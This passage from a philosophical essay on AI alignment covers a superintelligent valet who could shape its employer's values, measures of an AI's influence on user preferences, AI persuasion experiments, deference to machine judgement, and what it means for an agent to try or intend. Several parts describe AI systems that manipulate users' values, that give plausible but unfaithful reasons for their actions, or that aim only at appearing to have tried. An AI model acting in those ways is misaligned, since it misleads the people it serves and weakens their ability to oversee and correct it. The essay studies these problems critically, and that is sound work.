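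But the billionaire may be wrong about himself. He may claim to care only about whether his grandnephews are kind, while the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Or he may be going senile and want help deciding as he would have in his prime, but be badly mistaken about what he was like then. Armstrong asks whether the valet should keep the present billionaire in control, the past one, or the one he imagines he used to be.

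In another version, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could concentrate on administrative costs, on health or animals, or on moving stories. Each approach fits the billionaire's existing ideas but would leave him with different values, so whatever the valet does will help determine what his employer cares about.

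Unlike an ordinary valet, an all-knowing one would know in advance which charity the billionaire would pick after every possible lesson, so choosing a lesson would also mean choosing the charity. It could roll a die instead, but that wouldn't put the billionaire in charge either. Armstrong says much the same of his own practical suggestions, such as removing an AI's motive to manipulate people. He thinks that at best they would turn the AI's influence into a random walk.

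Designers can fairly easily list methods that a machine shouldn't use, such as lies, threats and emotional abuse. Armstrong thinks the list would be pointless if the machine could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation. Designers would instead have to compare what a person ends up valuing with what he should have ended up valuing, which would require the machine to know his true values. Armstrong then asks why the machine shouldn't simply maximise those values, since keeping the person in control would add very little.

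Christiano disagreed in the comments. He suggested asking the machine what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If it said it was trying to make him believe something, he could tell it to stop. If it lied, further questions would force it into increasingly elaborate lies, so such questions could distinguish a cooperating machine from one that was working hard to deceive him. Armstrong replied that a manipulative valet could truthfully answer that it was helping the billionaire write his will as well as he could.

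Another commenter, Wei Dai, raised a problem that could arise without any dishonesty. A machine with a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy might openly offer its best arguments, answer every question honestly, and still convince the user of something false. If the machine follows the user's current values, it will then follow the mistaken ones it has given him, and nothing will correct the error. Christiano said that the machine should follow the current user, and should influence his values only in the way he wants. He wasn't hoping for a machine that would rule out moral error. Dai still worried that small errors could grow, and that people may have very little idea of how they want their values to change.

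Rohin Shah, another commenter, thought that almost any of the lessons about charity would be acceptable if the valet had no ulterior motive. It would be wrong for the valet to steer the billionaire towards administrative costs to make its own job easier, but acceptable to do so because the billionaire was frugal and would care about them. Ideally, the valet would describe the ways it could persuade him and ask which he would endorse. This would give the billionaire a choice he wouldn't otherwise have had, although he would be relying on the valet's account of the alternatives.

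Yudkowsky answered that a corrigible machine may sometimes have no corrigible action available, and can then only say so. Armstrong accepted that this made the idea immune to his objection, because a valet that declines to teach doesn't have to choose the lesson. But he found it hard to see how a powerful machine could follow this rule and still do anything, since it inevitably influences people in many ways. The difficulty is greatest for an all-knowing machine. If it had to refuse every action that it foresaw would change what its user wanted, it would have to refuse nearly everything, and refusing can also change what people want.

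### Comparing the user with an untouched version of her

Instead of forbidding all influence, designers could limit how far a machine moves its user's values from where they would have been if it had done nothing. One proposal measures this by comparing two probability distributions over what the user might value, one for each case:

Similarity = exp(−D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose the billionaire, left to himself, would be equally likely to end up caring most about medical research or about animals. After the valet's lessons, he has a 90% chance of caring most about medical research. Then D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and the similarity is about 0.69. It would be 1 if the valet had left the odds unchanged. The proposal multiplies the similarity by a measure of how much power the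 machine gives the user, so both have to be high for the machine to get the best score. A large enough gain in power could still make up for some rewriting of the user's values.

The researcher who proposed this calls it overly simple and admits it has serious problems. It discourages good influence as well as bad. For example, it would discourage a conversation about the history of philosophy that leaves the user with views she is glad to have. The billionaire asked the valet to teach him, but by this measure the perfect lesson would teach him nothing about what to value. A machine might even try to undo what its user had learned from it.

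The comparison also goes wrong when other people are trying to influence her. If a swindler would have won her over had the machine done nothing, the machine lowers its score by protecting her, even if she asked it to. In an extreme case, it might manipulate her on the swindler's behalf to bring about the same outcome. Over a long period, it is also unclear what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. She might have switched off the idle machine and bought another that changed her values, which would give the first machine a reason to make the same changes.

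Comparing over a short period, such as with what she would value if the machine froze for the next minute, avoids much of this. The machine could then build her a defence against swindlers, since freezing for a minute would hardly change her values. But a machine that changed her views very slightly each minute could change them a lot over a year.

The measure has another gap because it depends only on the odds. Suppose the valet knew which cause the billionaire would have chosen and always persuaded him to choose the other. The odds would stay at 50–50 and the similarity at 1, even though the valet had reversed the billionaire's choice every time.

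### Which of the user's preferences count

Methods for aligning AI usually assume that people's preferences never change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and ask which of a person's preferences a machine should then satisfy. In one of their examples, Alice tells her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her a burger. Both orders are sincere, and the assistant has to disobey one of them.

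An AI system scored at each moment by what the person wants at that moment can sometimes score best by changing what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, to whom a system can show conspiracy theories. At first Bob doesn't believe in them and rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates each one at +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, a system that shows him one at every step totals −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten. So over any period longer than two steps, the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to maximising this kind of total.

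Judging everything by the person's original preferences would protect Bob, but only because he started as a sceptic. If he had started as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that served its user's initial preferences might encourage his unhealthy habits of thought, even if he would otherwise have begun to question them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate being a poet.

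Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count and find that each either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that in many situations the machine can do nothing. They also point out that the same numbers could describe a change we would welcome, as if Bob had hated opera, heard one, and loved it from then on. A machine therefore couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether it was corrupting Bob or educating him. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences count.

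The aim of giving H whatever H wants is ambiguous. Christiano's shopper could satisfy H by buying oranges, which H likes. If apples were cheaper, it could instead buy apples and talk H into preferring them, and H would still have the fruit H wanted. To rule this out, the aim has to count only wishes that H had before the shopper interfered or came to in a way H accepts.

The earlier test for whether a machine is following its user also becomes less reliable. Under that test, a machine is following its user if it would have acted differently had she wanted something else. A machine that persuades her to want something and then does it could pass, since it might well have carried out a different wish if the persuasion had failed.

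### How persuasive current systems are

Researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have measured how well current AI systems change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI trying to persuade them of it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

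The human persuaders had strong incentives, and all but the randomly chosen crowd workers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, picked the issues that everyone argued about and were paid for about eight hours of research beforehand. The table shows how many points each group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

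| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. The AI normally answered within a second, in messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human speed and length, it did only about as well as the coached debaters.

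In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage in the policy conversations to the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People seemed largely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false. So the AI influenced what people thought partly by telling them more than they could check, which is also how an agent gets his way in Aghion and Tirole's model.

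These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

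One conversation with an AI therefore doesn't seem to remake people's values. But even an influence that lasts an afternoon gives someone time to sign a will or sell a house. An assistant would also talk to its user day after day, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would prolong the effects or add to them.

The experiments also differ from the valet's case in that the systems were told to persuade, and they talked to strangers who had agreed to take part, mostly about public policy rather than their own lives. The results show that a system can influence people strongly when told to persuade them, but not how much an assistant would influence its user if it were only trying to help her.

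### Whether the user should obey the machine

If the machine knows so much more, perhaps the woman should take orders from it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis says that one party normally has authority over another when following it helps the other act on reasons that already apply to them. Railton's traveller Lonnie already had good reason to drink water, although he craved milk. If he would do better by following a machine's instructions about what to drink than by using his own judgement, the machine has authority over him on that matter. An all-knowing machine that was honest and meant well would pass this test on almost every subject.

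A principle proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom also seems to give control to the better-informed party. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, it holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. Because the principle is about what to believe, the woman can believe everything the machine tells her about damp and house prices and still decide what to do. But if the machine also has an opinion about which offer she ought to accept, then under the principle she should share that opinion, and it would then be odd for her to accept a different offer.

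The case for believing the machine rests on its record. Suppose the woman is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and the machine about 95%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree 32% of the time, and the machine is right in about 89% of those disagreements, so she will make more mistakes by following her own view than by following the machine's. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the position that people should therefore replace their own reasons with the verdict of a sufficiently reliable AI. He rejects it because such systems may have missed something the user knows, seem more reliable than they are, and often give no reasons that could replace the user's own.

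Lange advises users to weigh the AI's verdict together with their own evidence. They should defer to the AI unless the question falls outside the area where people have tested it, it shows bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence it plausibly didn't consider. This is sensible advice about real systems, but it gives the woman little protection from an all-knowing machine, because she can't know anything it has overlooked. If she should keep the final say, the reason can't be that she is likely to be right.

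A user can keep authority over ends while the machine decides the means, and this works well when the user has a definite goal and doesn't care how it is reached. A taxi passenger chooses where to go and leaves the route to the driver, who doesn't become her superior by knowing the roads. The division works less well for the woman selling her house, because her choice of buyer is a means of selling it but also decides whether it stays standing, which matters to her in itself. The machine may also know her ends better than she does, as the valet knew that the billionaire liked flattery.

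Knowing what someone wants doesn't confer the right to settle it. If the woman has no settled view about the hospice, there is no wish of hers for the machine to know about until her decision creates one. So the reply is strongest where there is nothing for the machine to know. It is weaker if some ends are better than others, whatever anyone wants. An all-knowing machine would know which ends were better, and on Raz's thesis that knowledge could give it authority over ends as well.

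Raz limits his thesis to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse or friends, even if someone else would choose better. Aghion and Tirole observe that employees care a great deal about keeping control over their clothes, hair and life outside work.

The Neo-Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) gave a different reason for people to judge some things themselves. According to *Wang Yangming on 'Unquestioning Obedience' and Epistemic Superiority*, he believed that everyone has a faculty for telling good from bad, which selfish desires can obscure but never destroy. People must use this faculty themselves to gain real moral knowledge, so those who know less may sometimes stand firm against those who know more. He also thought that nobody could fully understand what the ancient texts say about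 failure or unrequited love without experiencing these things. Wang didn't encourage people to dismiss authorities lightly, and he advised a correspondent who doubted the ancients to investigate thoroughly before rejecting them.

These are good reasons for the woman to make up her own mind about the hospice, but not for a nurse to make up her own mind about a dose. They also protect the woman only if she really does decide for herself. If the machine has arranged what she sees so that she will want to accept the offer, she feels that she is deciding, but the machine has largely decided for her. And even when a person should decide for herself, a machine doesn't necessarily have to do as she says. For example, she may be entitled to choose her own friends but not to order anyone to introduce her to them.

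Her right to give the machine orders would not depend on knowing more than it does. Such rights are common. Aghion and Tirole note that formal authority can come from ownership or a contract, and the woman is entitled to sell her house badly because it is hers. Gur lists fair procedures and the need to coordinate among the things that can support an authority's say-so, and neither requires the person in charge to be the better judge.

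This also shows that Raz's thesis doesn't reverse the roles, as it seemed to. The thesis may give the woman good reason to do what the machine recommends, but it doesn't release the machine from obeying her orders. Similarly, a patient may be foolish to refuse an operation that her surgeon knows she needs, but the surgeon still may not operate.

People do lose the right to decide when they understand too little, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wouldn't give the toddler in the self-driving car an off switch, and a court might not let the billionaire change his will once he was badly senile. But this kind of competence requires only a certain level of understanding, however much anyone else knows. The toddler can't understand what stopping the car would mean, and that would be true even if nobody else on the road knew any better. Patients don't lose the right to refuse operations when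 surgeons learn more. Similarly, a user who understands what she is deciding can remain competent even if the machine is as far ahead of her as an adult is of a toddler. If she can't grasp the options at all, she would need some other basis for a right to choose between them.

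## What it is to try

The woman selling her father's house may have the right to give the machine orders and still be unsure what she is asking for when she tells it, "Try to sell the house by spring." People usually say "try" to allow for failure, but an all-knowing machine would know from the start whether it was going to succeed. Christiano's condition for alignment also depends on this word, as it requires an AI to be trying to do what its operator wants.

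### Whether an agent certain of success is trying

The philosopher Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations*, "When I raise my arm I do not usually try to raise it." We would say that someone tried to raise their arm if it was numb or somebody was holding it down. *Are you trying?* (2016) observes that it would be odd to say that a man who toasts a bagel every morning tries to toast it, though he may have to try to slice it in two. Some philosophers conclude that people try to do something only when they might fail or face an obstacle. Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, calls this the doubt-or-difficulty condition.

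If the condition is correct, an all-knowing machine seldom tries to do anything, because it always knows the outcome and may find little difficult. If it finds the right buyer within a second, it has sold the house without trying to. Strictly, it has then failed to carry out the order, since the woman told it to try, although she would have little reason to complain. A devoted machine that always knew how to give its user what she wanted would also fail Christiano's condition, because it would be too capable to count as trying.

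The philosopher Paul Grice argued that "try" suggests doubt or difficulty, but that neither is part of its meaning. *Trying and Mental Causation* illustrates this kind of argument with a man who has eaten a whole pizza and says, "I ate half a pizza." His statement is misleading but true, because anyone who eats a whole pizza also eats half of it. In the same way, "she tried to sign her name" may be true of a woman who signed it easily, even though it suggests she had trouble. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, add that when you know you can raise your arm, you often also know that you would succeed if you tried. It would be strange to know this if being sure of success ruled out trying.

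On Grice's view, the machine can be certain it will sell the house and still be trying to sell it. The woman says "try" because she doubts it can manage the sale, but the word is accurate even if the machine has no such doubts.

But the pizza example shows only that a misleading remark can be true, not that every intentional action involves trying in the way that eating a whole pizza involves eating half. Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby argue for this by imagining an onlooker. O'Shaughnessy points out that "the president is sober this morning" is an odd remark, but the right reply to someone who insists that the president was drunk at breakfast. Suppose someone watching you cross a bridge wrongly thinks it is about to collapse. She might say that you are trying to cross, and she would be right, whether or not you reach the other side. Her doubts don't change what you are doing, so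 you would have been trying to cross even if nobody had doubted that you would make it.

O'Shaughnessy thinks there is always room for such doubts, because no situation "bears a charmed life". *Are you trying?* questions whether the bare possibility of failure is enough to make every action a case of trying. If an all-knowing machine can tell that the sale will go through, its situation does seem to bear a charmed life, so an argument that relied on a real chance of failure wouldn't apply to it. An argument that relies only on the onlooker's doubts still would, and the woman has plenty of doubts. When she sees the machine writing to buyers, she can truly say that it is trying to sell the house, even if it knows that it will succeed.

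Arthur Danto's telephone example, which Hornsby cites favourably, works less well for the machine. Danto dials Jones's number, doesn't reach him, and says he will try again. When he gets through, he has done nothing he didn't do the first time, so it seems he must have been trying both times. An all-knowing machine would dial only when Jones was going to answer, so there would be no failed attempt to compare with the success.

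A machine that knows every fact might still face uncertainty if some events aren't settled until they happen. If nothing yet determines which lottery balls will drop tomorrow, the machine knows only the odds, so even Wittgenstein could accept that it was trying to win.

### Trying, expecting and intending

People can intend a result without expecting it. In an example from Donald Davidson's essay "Intending", a man presses hard with his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He has no idea whether all ten will be legible, but if they are, he has made them intentionally. A machine with only a 30% chance of selling the house by spring could likewise be trying, and intending, to sell it by then.

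Holguín and Lederman think you can try to do something even when you are certain to fail. Suppose you push against a brick wall to show a wall-building company's shareholders that nobody can knock it down. If you only pretended to try, the demonstration would be a fraud. McGinn disagrees in *Trying*. He says he can't try to jump to the moon if he believes it is impossible, although he can try to jump part of the way, or act as if he were trying. But if the wall did fall over, it would be strange to say you had only been acting as if you were trying. Holguín and Lederman think you would more naturally say that you were trying to push it over, but only because you were sure you couldn't.

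You can also try without wanting to succeed. Holguín and Lederman imagine a chess game against a much stronger friend, who will be equally devastated if he loses or if he notices that you aren't doing your best. You don't care who wins. Since you have only a 1% chance of winning, the best thing to do is to try as hard as you can. Users might give a machine similar orders. The woman might tell it to try to break into her bank account because she wants to know whether a thief could, while hoping that it fails.

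Holguín and Lederman conclude that the chess player doesn't intend to win. Ludwig would say she does, because he thinks "she tried to win" just means she did something with the intention of winning. He considers an offer of a million euros to anyone who tries to run a mile in under five minutes, whether or not they succeed. The offer gives you a reason to try but no reason to succeed. Ludwig argues that it therefore gives you a reason to intend to run that fast. He even accepts that people can rationally intend what they believe to be impossible, provided they gain something by intending it.

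Michael Bratman uses an example about video games to argue that trying differs from intending. An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, steering a missile towards a target with each hand. She knows she can't hit both targets, and that hitting either one will shut down the other game. If each hand on its own would hit its target 30% of the time, using both could raise her chance of hitting one of them to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, so it makes sense to use both. Bratman says she is trying to hit each target, because each one separately guides what she does. But he thinks she can't rationally intend to hit each one. If she could, she could also rationally intend to hit both, which she knows is impossible.

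Ludwig replies that she is trying to hit one target or the other. He imagines a version of the game in which a player who hits only one target loses. She would still steer a missile towards each target, but she would be trying only to hit both, so steering towards a target isn't the same as trying to hit it. He also argues that trying to do two incompatible things is as irrational as intending to do them. This argument is less convincing, because people often try to get each of two full-time jobs when they know they could take only one.

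A machine that negotiates with two buyers for one house is in much the same position. We would naturally say it is trying to sell to each of them, although it intends only one sale. Whatever we call its attitude to each sale, it has to answer each buyer's questions and counter-offers in ways that make a sale to that buyer more likely. The chess player likewise has to look for winning moves and play them. Anyone who tells a machine to try is asking it at least to look for actions that make success more likely and to take them.

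### What makes an action an attempt

William James described a patient who had lost the feeling in his arm. With his eyes shut, the patient set about raising it while someone held it down. When he opened his eyes, he was astonished to find that it hadn't moved. According to *The Metaphysics of Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this case seems to have helped persuade O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby that trying is real and can occur even when the body does nothing. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben says we can place trying either in the mind, as something like an act of will, or in the world, which includes the agent's body.

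Ludwig thinks there is no such event. He takes "I tried to open the door" to be short for "I did something with the intention of opening the door", where the something could be turning a key or calling a locksmith. James's patient at least formed an intention to raise his arm at that moment, and Ludwig counts that as doing something. A machine that tries to send an offer while the network is down resembles the patient. If trying is an act of will, the machine can try only if it has a will, and Samuel denied that machines do. On Ludwig's account, the machine need only have done something with the right intention, though this leaves open whether a machine can have intentions.

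The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe also explains attempts in terms of intention. On his view, someone attempts a crime if their intention commits them to every element of the crime and each of these commitments guides what they do. An intention commits them to an element if the element is part of what they intend, or would come about if the intention worked as it should. An intention to sell the house by spring, for instance, commits the machine to a buyer having the money by then. This commitment guides the machine if, for example, it checks a buyer's finances and turns to another buyer when the first doesn't have the money.

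An attempt differs from an accidental contribution because it is guided by the goal. Suppose the machine heats the cellar because the woman feels cold. The heat also dries out the damp and makes a sale more likely, but the machine isn't heating the cellar to sell the house. It would have done the same if she had meant to keep it.

Duff (2012) objects in *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts* that Yaffe's view doesn't plausibly distinguish attempts from mere preparation. The line is hard to draw in ordinary speech too. Holguín and Lederman describe someone who promises a friend to try to climb Everest, trains hard, buys plane tickets to Nepal, and then has to cancel because of a pandemic. If a stranger asks whether he has ever tried to climb Everest, saying yes would be misleading, but if his friend asks whether he even tried, he can say that of course he did. A machine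 that spent all winter writing a marketing plan for the house could also say that it tried, and the woman might not be satisfied.

*Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen 2011) defines an attempt by comparing the agent's options. "Stit" is short for "sees to it that". In this logic, an agent knows what it is choosing but not what others are choosing at the same moment. For example, it may choose to open a door while someone on the other side chooses to hold it shut. The agent assigns a probability to each choice open to the others, and multiplies these probabilities when the result depends on several agents' choices. If the machine assigns 0.9 to the buyer accepting its price and 0.8 to the bank lending him the money, its chance of a sale is 0.72.

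Let P(φ | a) be the chance, by the agent's own estimate, that option a will bring about outcome φ. Choosing a is an attempt at φ if and only if:

P(φ | a) ≥ P(φ | b) for every option b, and P(φ | a) > P(φ | b) for at least one option b

Whether an option counts as an attempt depends on how it compares with the others. Buying a lottery ticket can be an attempt to win the jackpot even though it will almost certainly fail. The requirement that some option be strictly worse matters when all the machine's options give the same chance of a sale. Without it, each option would count as an attempt both to sell the house and not to sell it.

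Broersen agrees with Grice that an agent can be certain of success and still be trying. Its choice is an attempt at φ if that choice makes φ certain and another available choice would not have. But if every option has a 0 chance of success, none is worse than any other, so nobody in this logic can attempt to push over a wall that they know won't move. Broersen's agents also give nonzero probability to every choice that others could make, so they can be certain only of what would happen whatever anyone else did. A machine that could foresee everyone's choices would need a slightly different model.

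But requiring the option with the highest chance is too strong. Suppose the woman forbids the machine to mislead buyers. Advertising the house honestly gives a 0.90 chance of a sale by spring, hiding the damp gives 0.97, and doing nothing gives 0. If the machine advertises honestly, then by Broersen's definition it isn't attempting to sell the house, because it could have chosen something more likely to work. But it clearly is trying, and it would be perverse to say it could try only by disobeying her. The definition also has trouble with the lottery, since someone who buys one ticket could usually have bought two. Holguín and Lederman's example is an excellent tennis player who plays a weak opponent using her weaker hand. She is trying to win, but not in the way most likely to succeed.

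We could say that the machine is attempting an honest sale, which it can't achieve by hiding the damp. But then it doesn't follow, in Broersen's logic, that the machine is attempting a sale. We could instead compare only the permitted options. This gives the right answer for the machine but not for the tennis player, who is allowed to use her better hand. If we required only that the agent choose something better than one of the alternatives, rather than the best option, heating the cellar would count as an attempt to sell the house. To exclude it, we need something like Yaffe's requirement that the aim guide what the agent does. An aim can guide an agent that also respects limits for other reasons.

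### Promises to make an effort

Lawyers have long dealt with promises to try. Civil-law systems distinguish between duties of means and duties of result. A carrier who agrees to deliver a parcel normally owes a result, so having worked hard is generally no defence if the parcel never arrives. A surgeon normally owes careful treatment, and hasn't broken her agreement just because the patient dies.

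UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, distinguishes two duties in Article 5.1.4 of its Principles of International Commercial Contracts. A party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it. A party with a best-efforts duty must try as hard as "a reasonable person of the same kind" would in its position. According to Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings*, companies often use best-efforts promises in international contracts for tasks like getting clearance from antitrust authorities, or to weaken an otherwise stricter duty.

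It isn't always clear which duty a party owes. UNIDROIT lists four factors to consider: the wording of the contract, its price and other terms, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and how far the other party can influence performance. The woman's word "try" and her freedom to turn down every offer suggest a best-efforts duty. But if the machine knows how every buyer will respond, approaching them involves very little risk, which suggests a duty of result.

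For an all-knowing machine, the two duties are nearly the same. If any permitted way of selling the house by spring would work, the machine knows which one, and choosing a way that fails would not be its best effort. If none would work, no effort will produce a sale. The woman could judge the machine's efforts by the result if she knew whether a sale was possible. She doesn't know, so when the machine reports that it tried and failed, she can't tell whether it did its best.

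Under the best-efforts standard, she would compare the machine with a reasonable person "of the same kind", but a machine that is far more capable than everyone else has no peers. If she compares it with a human estate agent, it can meet the standard by doing very little. An agent might contact twenty likely buyers in a week, so the machine could contact twenty and stop, even if it could write to every likely buyer in the country within a minute. If she compares it with copies of itself, it would always pass, because they would presumably make the same effort, however small. Machines from other developers make a better comparison as long as some of them are about as capable, but similar training may have given them the same faults.

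Our idea of a reasonable effort depends on limits that people share, even though "reasonable" concerns what members of a group should do, which may be more than they usually do. Estate agents get tired and have other clients, so nobody expects them to ring buyers all night. A machine doesn't get tired, so it is hard to say when it has done enough. Trans-Lex also takes account of the nature of the contract and the interests of the parties, which would presumably rule out spending more on the sale than it is worth to the woman. Even so, she would need to know what else the machine could have done. If the agent were human, she could ask another agent.

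The comparison with other people also rules out some means that nobody has explicitly forbidden. A reasonable estate agent doesn't read a buyer's private email to find out how much the buyer would pay, even if the contract doesn't forbid it.

### What an order to try has to specify

An order to a machine without peers has to state the aim, the permitted means, the amount of effort, and when to stop. When the order is to a person, we normally infer these from comparison with other people.

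A machine asked to sell the woman's house should aim to sell it, not to have tried to sell it. In *Trying to Try* (2008), Yudkowsky complains that people who say they will try to flip a switch may aim only at having a plan that might flip it. Almost any effort then convinces them that they have tried their hardest. Holguín and Lederman argue that trying to try to do something is the same as trying to do it. If they are right, the people Yudkowsky describes are aiming to be able to say that they tried, which is different from trying to try. A machine might learn the same aim if its developers rewarded it for signs of effort, and the woman would get a long report on the housing market instead of a buyer.

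Sometimes the user wants the attempt for another purpose, and she should state that purpose in the order. When the woman tells the machine to try to break into her bank account, she wants to find out whether the account is secure. Once the machine has found a way in, it has no reason to move any money.

How she describes the aim also matters. Ludwig points out that a man trying to intimidate someone who talked back to him isn't necessarily trying to intimidate a Harvard professor, even if that person is one. In the same way, a machine trying to sell to the highest bidder isn't necessarily trying to sell to someone who will demolish the house, even if it knows the highest bidder will. If the woman wants the house to survive, she can't rely on the machine having no wish to see it demolished. She has to make its survival part of the aim, or forbid any sale that would lead to demolition.

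She should state limits on the means as prohibitions, not preferences. If she says only that she would prefer the machine not to mislead buyers, it may decide that raising the chance of a sale from 0.90 to 0.97 is worth a little deceit. But a list of prohibitions will probably have gaps, as in Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, because the machine can find methods she would never think of. She could instead list what the machine may do, such as advertising, showing people round and negotiating, and have it ask her about anything else. This is safer, but she would lose any harmless methods she couldn't understand well enough to approve, much as Conitzer's ants went without the antifungal.

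People often judge effort by strain, but a machine may never strain at anything. We can measure its effort by how much money, time and computing power it uses, and by how much of other people's attention it takes up. Suppose a sale by spring is worth £20,000 to the woman, and the machine can make one more likely by spending more of her money on permitted methods:

| Spending | Chance of a sale by spring | Expected gain after costs |
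|---|---|---|
| £500 | 0.80 | £15,500 |
| £2,000 | 0.90 | £16,000 |
| £10,000 | 0.93 | £8,600 |

A machine that took "best efforts" literally would spend £10,000 and leave her £7,400 worse off, on average, than if it had spent £2,000. She could set a budget, or tell the machine to spend more only when the extra chance of a sale is worth the extra cost to her.

Even an attempt that takes little effort needs a stopping point. *Are you trying?* describes a parent who has to ring his son's teacher to apologise for missing a cake sale. He calls once, doesn't get through and gives up, and his spouse complains that he didn't even try. He might reply that he did, but not very hard. If each call has a 40% chance of getting through, three calls have a 78% chance and ten have more than 99%, so someone trying to maximise the chance would always have a reason to ring again. Broersen's definition doesn't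 settle when to stop, because it covers only a single choice and its immediate result. A user could order a machine to stop after three calls or at six o'clock, and in any case when the user tells it to. The order should also specify what counts as success, since a machine that is 99.9% sure it has a binding contract for the house could go on checking indefinitely.

The machine should normally stop once it finds that no permitted method will work, and an all-knowing machine would know this before it started. If the woman said "try" only because she didn't know whether the house would sell by spring, the machine should tell her that it won't, instead of spending the winter showing people round. She may still want it to try, perhaps so that she can tell her sister they did everything they could. The machine can then put the house on the market. If it would accept a good offer if one came, it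 is doing more than pretending to try.

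## Whether a machine can intend anything

Ludwig thinks that trying requires an intention. If he is right and machines can't intend anything, then they can't try either, and no machine meets Christiano's condition for alignment, however well it serves its user.

Suppose the woman selling her father's house has a flight at seven in the morning and tells a language-model agent to make sure she catches it. The agent can act as well as reply because its developers have connected the model to a browser, a calendar and a means of payment. It checks the traffic and books a taxi for half past four, which puts one more car on the road. Most people would say that it intended her to catch the flight and didn't intend to add to the traffic. This may be literally true or only a convenient way of talking.

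The word "intention" has three uses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). We can intend to do something later, act with the intention of achieving something further, or do something intentionally. The agent might intend on Monday to book a taxi on Wednesday, fill in the booking form with the intention of getting its user to the airport, and book the taxi intentionally. Philosophers disagree about which of these uses explains the others.

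### Reasons, plans and predictions

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe counts an action as intentional if we can ask "Why?" about it in the sense of asking for the agent's reason. "No particular reason" is an acceptable answer, but "I didn't know I was doing that" shows that the question doesn't apply.

The taxi agent has several answers to the question "Why?" It is opening the firm's website to book a car, booking a car to get her to the airport by half past five, and getting her there so that she catches her flight. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, points out that such answers run in the opposite order to an agent's reasoning from end to means. The taxi agent would have started from the flight and worked back to the website.

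But a language model can give a good answer to "Why?" whether or not that answer is its real reason. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a test question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but mentioned the hint in their written reasoning only 20–30% of the time. If the taxi agent says it booked early because of roadworks, that may just be the sort of reason people give.

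Anscombe's best-known example suggests a test of intention that doesn't rely on what the agent says. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, recording what he puts in his basket. If either list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes the basket, but the detective changes his list. Suppose an agent's plan has a taxi coming at 4.30 in the morning, but the taxi firm confirms it for 4.30 in the afternoon. An agent that corrects the booking is using its plan as the shopper uses his list, while one that edits the plan to match the booking is only keeping a record.

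Anscombe also thought that people normally know what they are doing without observing themselves. An agent that reads its own log to find out why it opened a website seems closer to the detective, and it isn't clear whether current models have any better source of knowledge about their own actions.

Bratman starts from plans for the future. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, so an intention can exist before any action. He thinks an intention differs from a strong desire because it commits us, and this commitment shapes our later planning. If the agent intends on Monday to get its user to the airport on Thursday, it should look for a way to do so, turn down a breakfast meeting that would clash, and not reconsider the plan each time someone mentions taking a train instead.

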